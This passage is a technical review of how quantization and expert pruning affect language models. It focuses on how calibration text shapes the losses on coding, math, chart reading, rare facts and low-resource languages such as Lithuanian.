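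Quantization is often a better first step than removing experts. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 81.4% on a set of programming tests. Quantizing it to 4 bits with AWQ reduced it to a quarter of its size and the score to 80.5%, while removing half the experts reduced it to half its size and the score to 78.0%. Combining the two gave 77.6% at an eighth of the original size, compared with 28.6% for 2-bit quantization alone at the same size.

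### Matching text in OMP-MoE

REAP scores each expert separately, so it can keep two experts that do the same job. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, instead choose which experts to keep one at a time. The method records each expert's weighted output, V, on the calibration text. It starts with an empty layer and repeatedly adds the expert that brings the sum closest to the original output. If R is the part of the output still missing, adding an expert reduces the squared error by

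2⟨R, V⟩ − ‖V‖²,

where ⟨R, V⟩ measures how far the expert's output points in the missing direction. An expert that repeats what others already supply gains little. The method also lets some layers keep more experts than others.

This calculation sums over all calibration tokens without dividing by the number each expert received. An expert that received no tokens has a gain of exactly zero, so OMP-MoE still depends heavily on the calibration text.

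Li and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B using 64 sequences of WikiText. The model retained 93.3% of its average on six short tests but only 59.6% of its score on GSM8K. When they used 64 sequences of mathematical text instead, the GSM8K loss disappeared:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B, half the experts removed | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| uncompressed | 89.1 |
| OMP-MoE, WikiText | 53.1 |
| OMP-MoE, mathematics | 89.8 |
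| REAP, mathematics | 89.5 |
| EASY-EP, mathematics | 88.8 |

All 36 points lost with WikiText were therefore avoidable on this test. With mathematical text, the three methods' scores differed by only a point. Code text worked almost as well for programming. The uncompressed model scored 93.3% on HumanEval, and the three pruned versions scored between 87.2% and 89.6%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so OMP-MoE solved about three more than REAP. These matched runs covered only GSM8K and HumanEval, so they don't show how pruning with mathematical or code text affects performance on other tests.

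The gap between task-specific and generic calibration varies between models and methods. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cites a gap of at least nine points on GSM8K for Mixtral with another method, DiEP.

Models calibrated on general text sometimes keep their mathematical ability after pruning. vLLM calibrated REAP on 512 chat conversations and removed half the experts from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which retained 99.8% of its score on a version of GSM8K. Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has 64 experts per layer, retained 17%. vLLM attributes the difference to less redundancy among Moonlight's experts. Without a run calibrated on mathematical text, it is unclear how much of Moonlight's loss a better calibration set could have prevented.

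### Studies that found small differences

An October 2026 study, *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found much smaller effects. It pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by searching each layer for the set of experts that best reproduced the original output. The calibration texts were competition problems from MATH, web pages from C4, and a private Traditional Chinese corpus that covered 26 subject areas and included passages language models had rewritten for variety.

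| gpt-oss-20b | MathQA (%) | MMLU (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 36.5 | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| pruned, MATH | 40.8 | 58.5 | 49.7 |
| pruned, C4 | 38.9 | 61.7 | 50.3 |
| pruned, diverse corpus | 40.5 | 61.1 | 50.8 |

The specialized and general texts each did best on the test one would expect, and the diverse corpus came close to the best on both. But the averages are only about a point apart, and all three pruned models beat the original, which is suspicious. Li and colleagues tested the same search method on the same model, with a cap on the number of expert sets it could try. Their unpruned model had nearly the same MMLU score, 56.6%, which fell to 54.7% with a quarter of the experts removed and 36.7% with half removed. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that, in biomedical tests, expert pruning harmed GPT-OSS more than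 it harmed Qwen models with larger pools of experts.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) compared the experts kept with different calibration sets. When eight experts were kept per layer, changing the subject of the calibration text replaced 22 to 30% of them, while changing the amount of text or the sequence length replaced less than 9%. Yet where a quarter or slightly more of the selection differed, final accuracy changed by only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

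That accuracy was measured on short tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU. Neither study compared calibration texts on writing programs or working through long solutions, the tasks on which Lasby and colleagues and Li and colleagues found the largest losses.

### Photographs and charts

The same problem arises in models that also take images as input. These models turn an image into tokens and send them through the same experts as the text. Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, scored each expert by how much its layer's output changes when that expert is removed. The main calibration set held 1,000 samples from ShareGPT4V, mostly conversations about natural images.

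Removing half of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's experts lowered its score on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, from 85.3% to 69.6%. When Kim replaced 300 of the calibration samples with charts and written reasoning about them, the score rose to 83.5%, recovering 89% of the loss. Scores on two other image tests barely changed, and the score on a third rose by 4.1 points.

Kim's score averages over all the tokens it covers, including those that never reach the expert. An expert used mainly for charts therefore scores low on a set of photographs, however important it is for charts. Kim tested the mixed set on only one model, but kept the method, the number of samples and the share of experts removed the same in the comparison.

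### A published coding model

The chip company Cerebras, where several of REAP's developers work, released *Qwen3-Coder-REAP-25B-A3B* for anyone to download. It made the model by reducing the experts in each layer of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 128 to 103. The calibration set contained programming instructions, function calls and records of agents fixing software.

The model card reports almost no loss on tasks that resemble this calibration mixture. Scores rose from 92.1% to 94.5% on HumanEval, stayed at 35.2% on LiveCodeBench, and fell from 63.2% to 62.2% on a function-calling test. Scores on three tests of customer-service agents each changed by less than two points.

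The card includes no tests of refusals, general knowledge or languages other than English, and a brief search of arXiv found no refusal test of the model. These gaps matter because the choice of experts can affect such abilities. *FN-Prune* (2026) cites work on selecting experts to protect safety, but Cerebras describes no such step.

Lasby and colleagues' results give only a rough idea of how much general knowledge the published model might have lost. When REAP removed a quarter of the experts using calibration data aimed at coding, MMLU scores fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 10.6 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The published model is close in size to Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it was pruned slightly less and calibrated on a broader mixture.

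## Common and rare facts

A language model stores facts, such as who directed a film or where a politician was born, as well as skills like coding. Researchers call facts about widely known subjects head knowledge and facts about little-known ones tail knowledge. A common claim is that compressed models lose tail knowledge first. An average score over all questions could hide such a loss. The calibration set would be a likely cause, because a small sample of web pages mentions few obscure people.

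### Where the claim comes from

The claim comes from research on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked how a network could lose most of its weights but almost none of its accuracy. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they compared the pruned networks' most common label with the unpruned networks' most common label. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar, whether or not the unpruned networks' label was right.

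| Weights removed | Accuracy (%) | Images with a changed label | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0 | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 5,136 | 637 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only four points, but the usual label changed on a tenth of the test images. The losses were also more concentrated than the gains, and the classes that did worse than average fell much further than the others rose.

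The smaller counts may not be effects of compression. Rounding the weights to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet the comparison still found 2,019 changed labels and 58 affected classes. Hooker and colleagues trained each group of networks separately, so about 2,000 changed labels probably reflect ordinary differences between training runs. A 5% significance test on 1,000 classes would also flag about 50 by chance. The effect on classes is therefore clear from 50% sparsity, and the effect on individual images from 70%.

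Many of the affected images were difficult or ambiguous. Unpruned networks classified 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. A fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label. ImageNet has similar numbers of photographs for most classes, so it is a poor test of whether pruning affects rare classes more. The evidence about rarity came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where uncommon attributes were over-represented among the affected images.

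Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruning classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no disease and 88 of the rarest condition. Rarer conditions generally lost a fifth of their score at lower sparsity than common ones. This happened with all four pruning methods, including one that deleted weights at random, so a biased importance score cannot be the whole explanation.

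The study's scoring method may exaggerate the pattern. It used average precision, which for a random ranking is roughly the share of images that show the condition. In the X-ray test set, that share is 38% for "no finding" and 0.3% for the rarest condition. A network so damaged that it ranked images at random would therefore keep a good part of its score on "no finding" but almost none on the rarest condition.

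### Early studies of stored facts

The first studies of language models tested whether compression damaged stored facts, without separating famous subjects from obscure ones. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) applied magnitude pruning to BERT and similar models, then had them fill in missing words in factual sentences. They found that knowledge declined rapidly beyond 50% sparsity.

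In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how well pruned models recall facts stored in their weights and use facts supplied in the prompt. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value. For questions answered from memory, the limit was 30% or 40%, depending on the test. It rose to 50% or 60% when the prompt included a passage with the answer. When the passage contradicted the real answer and the model had to follow the passage, the limit was 70%.

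Smaller, unpruned models showed the same split. Replacing the 30-billion-weight OPT model with the 13-billion-weight one lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory, but a model with 6.7 billion weights was good enough when the prompt contained the answer. This suggests that a network with fewer weights holds fewer facts, whether it was pruned or trained at that size, but it doesn't show which facts are lost first.

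### Three ways to compare losses

The answer can depend on how one measures the loss. The following invented scores are for a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%.

| Invented example | Before (%) | After (%) | Points lost | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common facts | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 64% |
| rare facts | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 33% |

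Accuracy on common facts falls from 80 to 60 points, and accuracy on rare facts falls from 40 to 30. Common facts lose twice as many points, partly because they started with a higher score, but both groups keep 75% of their original score. However, 25 points of each score could come from guessing. Without those points, common facts fall from 55 to 35 and rare facts from 15 to 5, so rare facts lose a larger share. The same results could therefore support the claim that compression harms common facts more, rare facts more, or both equally, depending on the measure.

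### Exam knowledge and knowledge of characters

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) support the traditional claim in *ACE-Compression*. They compressed six models of 7 to 70 billion weights and compared the results on two multiple-choice tests. C-Eval has about 14,000 Chinese exam questions on many school and university subjects. RoleEval has 6,000 questions about real people and fictional characters, which they treat as a test of rare knowledge. They conclude that role-specific knowledge is more fragile than broad knowledge, and that pruning widens the gap.

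The averages below come from their results tables, using the Chinese version of RoleEval. The last two columns subtract the 25% expected from guessing. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

| Compression | C-Eval | RoleEval | C-Eval above guessing | RoleEval above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization, three methods | 97.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| 50% SparseGPT, unstructured | 81.4 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 55.8 |
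| 50% SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 61.5 | 61.0 | 38.3 | 24.0 |

Ordinary retention supports the conclusion only weakly. Under the 2:4 pattern, the two averages differ by half a point, and some models show the opposite result. Llama-3.1-8B kept 68% of its RoleEval score and only 57% of its C-Eval score. However, its remaining RoleEval score was 26.9%, barely better than guessing, so the score could hardly have fallen further.

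After correcting for guessing, the gap is about 7 points under quantization and 14 under both kinds of pruning. RoleEval then does worse in 11 of the 12 pruned models, compared with 8 before the correction. The corrected figures support Ning and colleagues' case more strongly than the retention figures they rely on.

The weakness of this comparison is that C-Eval and RoleEval differ in subject and difficulty as well as in how common the knowledge is, and many of RoleEval's characters are famous. Language may also matter. Ning and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on English instructions, and with the 2:4 pattern Qwen2.5-14B kept 62% of its score on the English version of RoleEval but 49% on the Chinese version. Some of the loss therefore has to do with answering in Chinese, although C-Eval is in Chinese too.

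### The same questions sorted by popularity

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing common and rare subjects within one test. They compressed instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with 11 methods, each at several strengths. They dropped one method, which had ruined two of the models, and analysed 35 settings per model.

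The main test Wu and colleagues used, PopQA, has about 14,000 short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They sorted the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, then split them into three equal groups called head, middle and tail. The model has to write the answer, so random guesses are almost never right. Their other test, Head-to-Tail, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects, split into three groups in a similar way.

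Before compression, Llama answered head questions correctly about 30 percentage points more often than middle or tail questions. After compression, accuracy usually stayed highest on head questions. But on PopQA, the tail kept a larger share of its original accuracy than the head in 104 of the 105 settings. The exception was Qwen3-8B quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, where the difference was 1.5 points. Because the head also starts with higher accuracy, it generally loses more percentage points as well as a larger share of its accuracy.

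The size of the difference depends on the method. With GPTQ, AWQ or OmniQuant at 4 bits, every group's retention was within 5.3 points of the model's overall retention. With 50% unstructured pruning, tail retention was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure and head retention 1.3 to 13.8 points below it. With the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns, tail retention was 22.7 to 39.5 points above the overall figure. In many of the most heavily compressed models, the differences shrank again because accuracy was close to zero in every group.

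Retention has a drawback here, because it counts answers that become right by luck. Suppose a model knows 10 of 100 tail facts, forgets 3 and happens to get 3 others right. Its retention is 100%, although it has forgotten nearly a third of what it knew. Lucky gains like this help the tail most, because the tail starts with the most wrong answers and the fewest right ones. Wu and colleagues also counted losses alone, as the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, and this gives a stricter test:

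| Settings out of 105 in which | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| the tail retained a larger share of its accuracy than the head | 104 | 82 |
| the head lost a larger share of its correct answers than the tail | 93 | 48 |

The PopQA result mostly holds. On Head-to-Tail, common (head) facts lost the larger share in slightly fewer than half of the settings, so newly correct answers probably account for much of the advantage of rare (tail) facts there. Neither test shows that models consistently lose rare facts first.

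PopQA may also overstate how well tail facts survive pruning. Some of its questions ask which sport a person plays or which country a place is in, and a model can often guess the answer from the name. If a model's few correct answers about obscure subjects are largely guesses, pruning may leave them intact because they never depended on a stored fact. One result fits this explanation. After ShortGPT removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19% of its correct tail answers but 38 to 40% of its correct middle and head answers. If popularity itself made facts fragile, the loss for the middle group would probably fall between the other two. Comparing head and tail separately for each type of question would help settle this.

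The two studies therefore conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest. Ning and colleagues found that one test was more fragile than another, while Wu and colleagues found that questions about famous subjects were more fragile than other questions of the same kind. Wu and colleagues' comparison is closer to the original claim, and their result goes against that claim.

### Confidence in newly wrong answers

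Users could cope better with lost facts if the model had low confidence in its answers about them. Wu and colleagues measured confidence on questions that a model answered correctly before compression but incorrectly afterwards. They took the probability the model assigned to its own answer and used a fifth of the questions to rescale it, so that answers with a confidence of 0.5 were right about half the time.

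Even mild compression caused many new errors. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, Llama missed 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Its median confidence in these wrong answers was 0.50 for tail questions, 0.56 for middle questions and 0.60 for head questions. Wanda at 30% sparsity gave almost the same error rate and similar confidence. The uncompressed Llama answers only 26% of PopQA questions correctly, so a confidence of 0.5 or 0.6 suggests that an answer is about twice as likely to be right as usual. A program that discarded only low-confidence answers would therefore keep many of these errors.

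The greater confidence about famous subjects did not hold across all models and settings. Median confidence in lost answers was higher for the head than for the tail in 55 of 105 cases on PopQA and 78 on Head-to-Tail.

Stronger compression sometimes made the model lose facts long before its confidence fell. Llama's tail confidence fell to 0.03 with 2-bit GPTQ, but by then the model had lost 97% of its correct answers. With 2-bit OmniQuant, confidence stayed around 0.4 even though overall accuracy was below 2%, which is puzzling because the adjustment should have lowered confidence to match accuracy.

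Written answers can also score higher as knowledge gets worse. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Ning and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B chose the true answer from a list 40.4% of the time before 2:4 pruning and 28.5% after. But an automatic score of how closely its written answers resembled the reference answers rose from −0.60 to −0.18. Ning and colleagues warn against reading this rise as improved truthfulness.

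### Whether the calibration text is to blame

Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text, so it offers a way to test whether the text causes the difference between common and rare facts. Wu and colleagues ran it at the same sparsities as Wanda and SparseGPT, both calibrated on C4. Perplexity on WikiText shows how much more damage it did overall:

| Weights removed | Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
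|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 7.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 30% | magnitude | 14.6 | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| 30% | Wanda | 9.3 | 11.0 | 12.9 |
| 30% | SparseGPT | 9.6 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| 50% | magnitude | 177.7 | 28.9 | 65.8 |
| 50% | Wanda | 12.7 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| 50% | SparseGPT | 15.5 | 14.0 | 20.1 |

Despite this, the tail kept the larger share under all three methods. The only PopQA exception among the 105 settings was an AWQ model, so all nine magnitude-pruned models fit the pattern. At 50% sparsity, the tail's advantage ranged from 16.5 to 28.4 points across the three methods and three models. Calibrating on C4 therefore preserved much more of the model but did not create the pattern. It may have changed the size of the advantage, since a range of 12 points leaves room for differences between methods.

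The gap that Ning and colleagues found also appears without calibration text. BitsAndBytes, a data-free 4-bit method, kept an average of 97.2% of C-Eval scores and 93.5% of Chinese RoleEval scores. AWQ, which uses calibration data, kept 97.4% and 96.4%, so if anything it preserved the supposedly rare knowledge better.

This is consistent with the two-weight example, in which pruning removed a large weight because its input was rare in the calibration text. A calibration set is so small that almost every individual fact is rare in it. Wu and colleagues used 32 sequences of 512 tokens for pruning, a sixteenth of the usual amount. A sample of that size mentions hardly any of the people and places in PopQA, whether famous or obscure, so it does little to make a pruning method favour one group over the other.

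None of these experiments varied the calibration text while holding the method fixed. Wu and colleagues used only C4, and Ning and colleagues pruned every model with the same collection of instructions. Xu and colleagues' general-ability scores, half of which come from trivia questions, suggest that the choice of text can affect how many facts a model retains, but they did not sort the questions by popularity. A direct experiment would prune one model twice with the same method, once using encyclopedia articles about famous subjects and once using articles about obscure ones, and then compare how well the two pruned models retain head and tail facts about subjects that appear in neither set.

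## Languages with little training data

Language models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, note that English makes up 42.6% of a recent archive from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and Lithuanian 0.17%. Compression could harm a model's performance in a language with little training data in two ways. The model's grasp of the language may be fragile, so that any compression damages it, or an English calibration set may make the weights the language depends on look unimportant. Better calibration text can fix only the second problem.

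### Losses across languages

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, carried out the first broad study of the question. They quantized four multilingual models from the company Cohere and tested them in up to 23 languages on exam questions, mathematics, translation and answering in the language the user asked for. Where a method needed calibration text, they used 128 English samples. Languages that don't use the Latin alphabet lost slightly more at 4 bits:

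| Model and 4-bit method | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (103B), one scale per group of weights | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Command R+ (103B), one scale per column | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Command R (35B), one scale per group | −0.4% | −1.5% |
| Aya 23 (8B), bitsandbytes | −3.0% | −3.7% |

The Command figures exclude mathematics, where the differences were larger but less consistent. With one scale per group, Command R's mathematics score fell by 2.2% in English and by an average of 13.1% in five other languages. Command R+ lost more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3.0%).

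The amount of training data, rather than script, may explain why some languages lose more under compression. Cohere doesn't publish its training data, so Marchisio and colleagues used the amount of text in mC4, a multilingual web collection, as a proxy for how much each language had. Languages with less text tended to lose more, and the relationship grew stronger with heavier compression. But the comparison covers only nine languages, and the three with the least text (Korean, Chinese and Arabic) all use non-Latin scripts, so it can't separate the effect of script from the effect of data. All nine also have far more text than a low-resource language such as Zulu.

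Human evaluation showed much more damage than automatic tests did. Native speakers compared answers from Command R+ before and after 4-bit quantization on 150 demanding prompts per language. Marchisio and colleagues report a drop of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese, compared with 0.3% and 1.7% on the automatic tests. However, the two sets of figures use different units. The human figure appears to show how far the quantized model's share of wins fell below one half, relative to one half, so a drop of 16% means that it won about 42% of the comparisons. With 150 prompts, each language's drop has a standard error of about 8 points. The average drop of 10.5% across four languages is good evidence of damage that the tests missed, but the differences between languages could easily be noise. The ratings also showed no gap between scripts, with average drops of 10.6% for French and Spanish and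 10.3% for Japanese and Korean.

Later work included languages with much less training text. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on translation between English and 55 languages, and scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. When they rounded Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, its score for translation into English fell by 0.3 points for French, 1.5 for Japanese, 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam. Marie and Fujita warn that COMET scores are not comparable between language pairs, but differences in scale are unlikely to explain a gap this large. English calibration text cannot be the cause, because bitsandbytes uses no calibration text. Meta's list of supported languages doesn't explain the pattern either, because it leaves out Japanese as well as Bengali and Malayalam.

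The gap widened at 2 bits. Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points when translating from English into Japanese or French, and about 17 when translating into Bengali or Malayalam. The 2-bit version used an importance matrix made from English Wikipedia text, which may have contributed to the gap. Languages that a model already handles poorly can also seem unaffected by compression because their scores were low to begin with. Qwen3-8B scored only 42.0 on translation into Zulu before compression, and 43.0 after 4-bit rounding with bitsandbytes.

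Two studies from August 2026 found that quantizing small models harms performance more in some languages than in others. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) quantized two 3-billion-weight models to 3 bits with GPTQ and found that perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in eight languages. Performance dropped most in low-resource languages and some non-Latin scripts, and in the worst cases the models stopped producing valid answers.

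Pruning can affect languages just as unevenly. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite an experiment in which removing half of a model's weights with Wanda lowered accuracy on written answers by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

### Quantizing with text in other languages

Chimoto and colleagues kept the amount of calibration text fixed and changed its language. They used five single-language sets and three multilingual mixtures to quantize Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, then measured perplexity in ten languages, seven of them African. For Llama, they also tested the GPTQ versions on short tasks, including Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions:

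| Calibration text | Perplexity, AWQ | Perplexity, GPTQ | Global MMLU, GPTQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.9 | 21.6 | 48.9 |
| French | 15.0 | 21.2 | 48.3 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| isiXhosa | 14.5 | 19.9 | 47.2 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 24.9 | 44.3 |
| ten languages, equal shares | 14.7 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| 112 languages, sampled evenly | 14.6 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| multilingual, not balanced | 14.7 | 19.5 | 50.0 |

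The largest improvement over English calibration text was 3.52 points, with GPTQ and the ten-language mixture. The largest improvement with AWQ was 0.35 points. A smaller gain is expected there because AWQ uses little information from the calibration text beyond average activation sizes. On Qwen, the ten-language mixture improved GPTQ's reported average by about 1.4 points.

An average of perplexities gives the most weight to the language the model predicts worst. IsiXhosa, a southern African language, has a perplexity of 89 with English calibration and 77 with the mixture, which accounts for a third of the 3.52-point average improvement. But perplexity fell in all ten languages, including by 17% in Swahili and 27% in Sotho. It fell by 1% even in English, which made up only a tenth of the mixture.

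Comparisons with the uncompressed model are less trustworthy. Its average perplexity is 15.8, which is worse than every AWQ version. For Zulu, the reported perplexity fell from 13.4 to 10.2 after AWQ with English calibration text. Rounding weights shouldn't help that much, so the rows may come from different test conditions. The same doubt applies to the result that plain 4-bit rounding without calibration text (perplexity 19.6) beat GPTQ with English text (21.6).

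The task scores improved much less than perplexity. Each Global MMLU average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the best mixture's 1.6-point lead over English could easily be due to chance. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, all eight averages lie within 1.3 points of each other. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, no calibration set beat English by more than 0.9 points. The standard errors reflect the choice of test questions but not the variation from drawing new calibration samples.

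The only clear change came from Swahili calibration, which lowered the Global MMLU average by 4.6 points, about three standard errors. More than half of that drop came from French, where accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that Swahili text produced too narrow a range of activations, so that larger values were clipped later. That explanation does not fit GPTQ well, because GPTQ here rounded only the weights and left the activations at 16 bits. The damage more likely came from the corrections that GPTQ makes to later weights.

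Lower perplexity in a language did not guarantee better answers in that language. Calibrating GPTQ on Chinese instead of English improved Chinese perplexity from 12.2 to 11.2 but lowered Chinese XNLI accuracy from 39.2% to 35.3%. Calibrating on Swahili did the reverse, worsening Swahili perplexity from 8.7 to 9.6 but raising Swahili XNLI accuracy from 38.1% to 40.2%. Chimoto and colleagues report that perplexity and accuracy are negatively correlated across calibration sets, which would support using perplexity as a guide. But their six rank correlations range from −0.14 to −0.70, and none reaches the roughly −0.74 needed for significance with eight calibration sets.

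Thomas tried to repair quantized models by adding a small trained correction for each language. The corrections reversed 70 to 83% of the increase in perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17 to 28% of the lost accuracy on Global MMLU.

Calibration text in the same language as a task does not always give the best results on that task. In *Frequency Matters* (2026), a model compressed with Chinese calibration text did better on Spanish exam questions than one compressed with Spanish text, and Spanish text often gave the best results on Chinese tests. If the differences are as small as most of those on Global MMLU, chance would often determine which calibration language scored highest.

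### Importance matrices in three languages

*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen, 2025) found no benefit from changing the language of the calibration text. The experiment used llama.cpp to compress Llama 3.3 70B to about 4, 3 and 2 bits, with importance matrices from English, Norwegian and Malayalam versions of the same text, and tested each compressed model in English and Norwegian. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, no model differed significantly from the one made with English text (p > 0.237 in every case). On free-form questions answered in English, the 2-bit models made with Norwegian and Malayalam text both differed from the English one at p < 0.05, but neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

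This is good evidence against a large effect in these conditions, but weaker evidence against a small one. With 2,000 questions, a score varies by about one point by chance, so a study of this size would usually fail to detect a true difference of less than about three points. The gains from multilingual calibration on Global MMLU were smaller than that.

The choice of languages matters more than the statistics. Norwegian shares an alphabet and many words with English, and a 70-billion-weight model handles it well. Malayalam is the language most likely to need its own calibration text, but Borgersen never tested the models in it. GPT-4o translated the Norwegian text from English, so the text covered the same topics as the original and may have kept some English phrasing. Borgersen thinks this had little effect. Results from Chimoto and colleagues offer some support, since they followed the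 same pattern with translated text and text originally written in each language.

Marie and Fujita came closest to running the missing test. They made importance matrices for Llama-3.1-8B from ordinary English or Bengali web text and had the compressed models translate in both directions. At 4 bits, the choice of text changed COMET scores by no more than 0.2 points. At 2 bits, Bengali text improved the translations involving Bengali. Their 4-bit result agrees with Borgersen's, but their 2-bit result does not. The difference could come from the smaller model, a language the model is weaker in, or the different task.

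### Japanese text and mathematics

Changing the calibration language can also damage seemingly unrelated skills. He et al. quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4 bits with GPTQ, calibrating with web text in several languages. The model scored 31.2% on mathematics with English text and 16.7% with Japanese text. Its coding score fell from 34.8% with English to 13.3% with the worst language.

The English calibration text may differ from the others in source as well as language. He and colleagues describe all the texts as subsets of C4, but the English scores are identical to those they list elsewhere for WikiText. The Llama model scored higher on coding with English C4 text than with WikiText, so a mix-up is unlikely to have exaggerated the drop in coding scores.

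Switching the calibration data from English to Chinese lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's coding score by only 3.8%, compared with 54.3% for the Llama model. This may be because Chinese is one of Qwen's main training languages. The type of test probably matters too. When Chimoto and colleagues calibrated a similar Llama model on Chinese, also with 4-bit GPTQ, its English score on the multiple-choice test Global MMLU did not fall.

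### Pruning with text in the target language

In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), Kurz, Chen and colleagues used Wanda and SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama-3 and Aya-23 models. They calibrated on web text in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish or Swahili, using four times the usual number of tokens, and averaged the smaller models' results over three runs.

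Perplexity in a language was nearly always lowest when the calibration data was in that language. When Llama-3-8B was pruned with SparseGPT, its perplexity on Swahili was 28.6 after English calibration and 14.0 after Swahili calibration. On Arabic, it was 34.4 after English calibration and 17.2 after Arabic calibration. The improvement was smaller with Wanda, where the same change in calibration language lowered perplexity on Swahili from 35.5 to 24.0.

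Matching the calibration language to the evaluation language helped task scores less reliably. The matching language gave the best result in 26 of 50 comparisons, 18 of 25 with SparseGPT but only 8 of 25 with Wanda. Kurz and colleagues conclude that matching is a reasonable choice but not a dependable one. That seems fair, since 26 is well above the seven or so expected if the choice among the seven calibration languages made no difference.

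Some individual scores are puzzling. The unpruned Llama-3-8B answered 58.2% of English questions correctly on Belebele, a reading test, while the version pruned with SparseGPT using English calibration text answered 71.4% correctly. Pruning half a network is unlikely to improve its reading, so the original may have had trouble with the format of the questions. If so, retention on this test would be misleading.

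The results for factual questions are easier to interpret. MKQA asks the same questions in every language, and the model has to answer from memory. After pruning with SparseGPT, Llama-3-8B retained these shares of its original score:

| Language of the questions | English calibration | Calibration in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 53% |
| Spanish | 44% | 44% |
| German | 36% | 39% |
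| Russian | 35% | 45% |
| Arabic | 11% | 39% |

English calibration text caused much of the damage in Arabic and some of it in Russian, but made almost no difference in German or Spanish. Even when the calibration text was in the language being tested, every other language kept less of its performance than English did, leaving a gap of 8 to 14 points. The Arabic figures are rough because the unpruned model scored only 8.9 out of 100 in that language.

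The remaining gap does not always appear. With calibration text in the same language as the test, Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained to be multilingual, kept 37% of its score in English and 36% in Arabic, but only 27% in German.

### Lithuanian and expert pruning

Calibration language has its largest effect in expert pruning. In November 2026, Rasymas and Kvedaras published tests of four mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4. They removed a quarter or half of the experts with REAP, which scores an expert by its average weighted output on the tokens it receives. The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or half of each, and came from either Wikipedia or the proceedings of the European Parliament. The parliamentary text exists in both languages, so the subject matter was the same in those runs.

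Removing a quarter of the experts using English calibration data lowered accuracy on Belebele by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One pruned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 93.3% of the English questions correctly, one point less than before pruning, but its accuracy in Lithuanian fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below chance.

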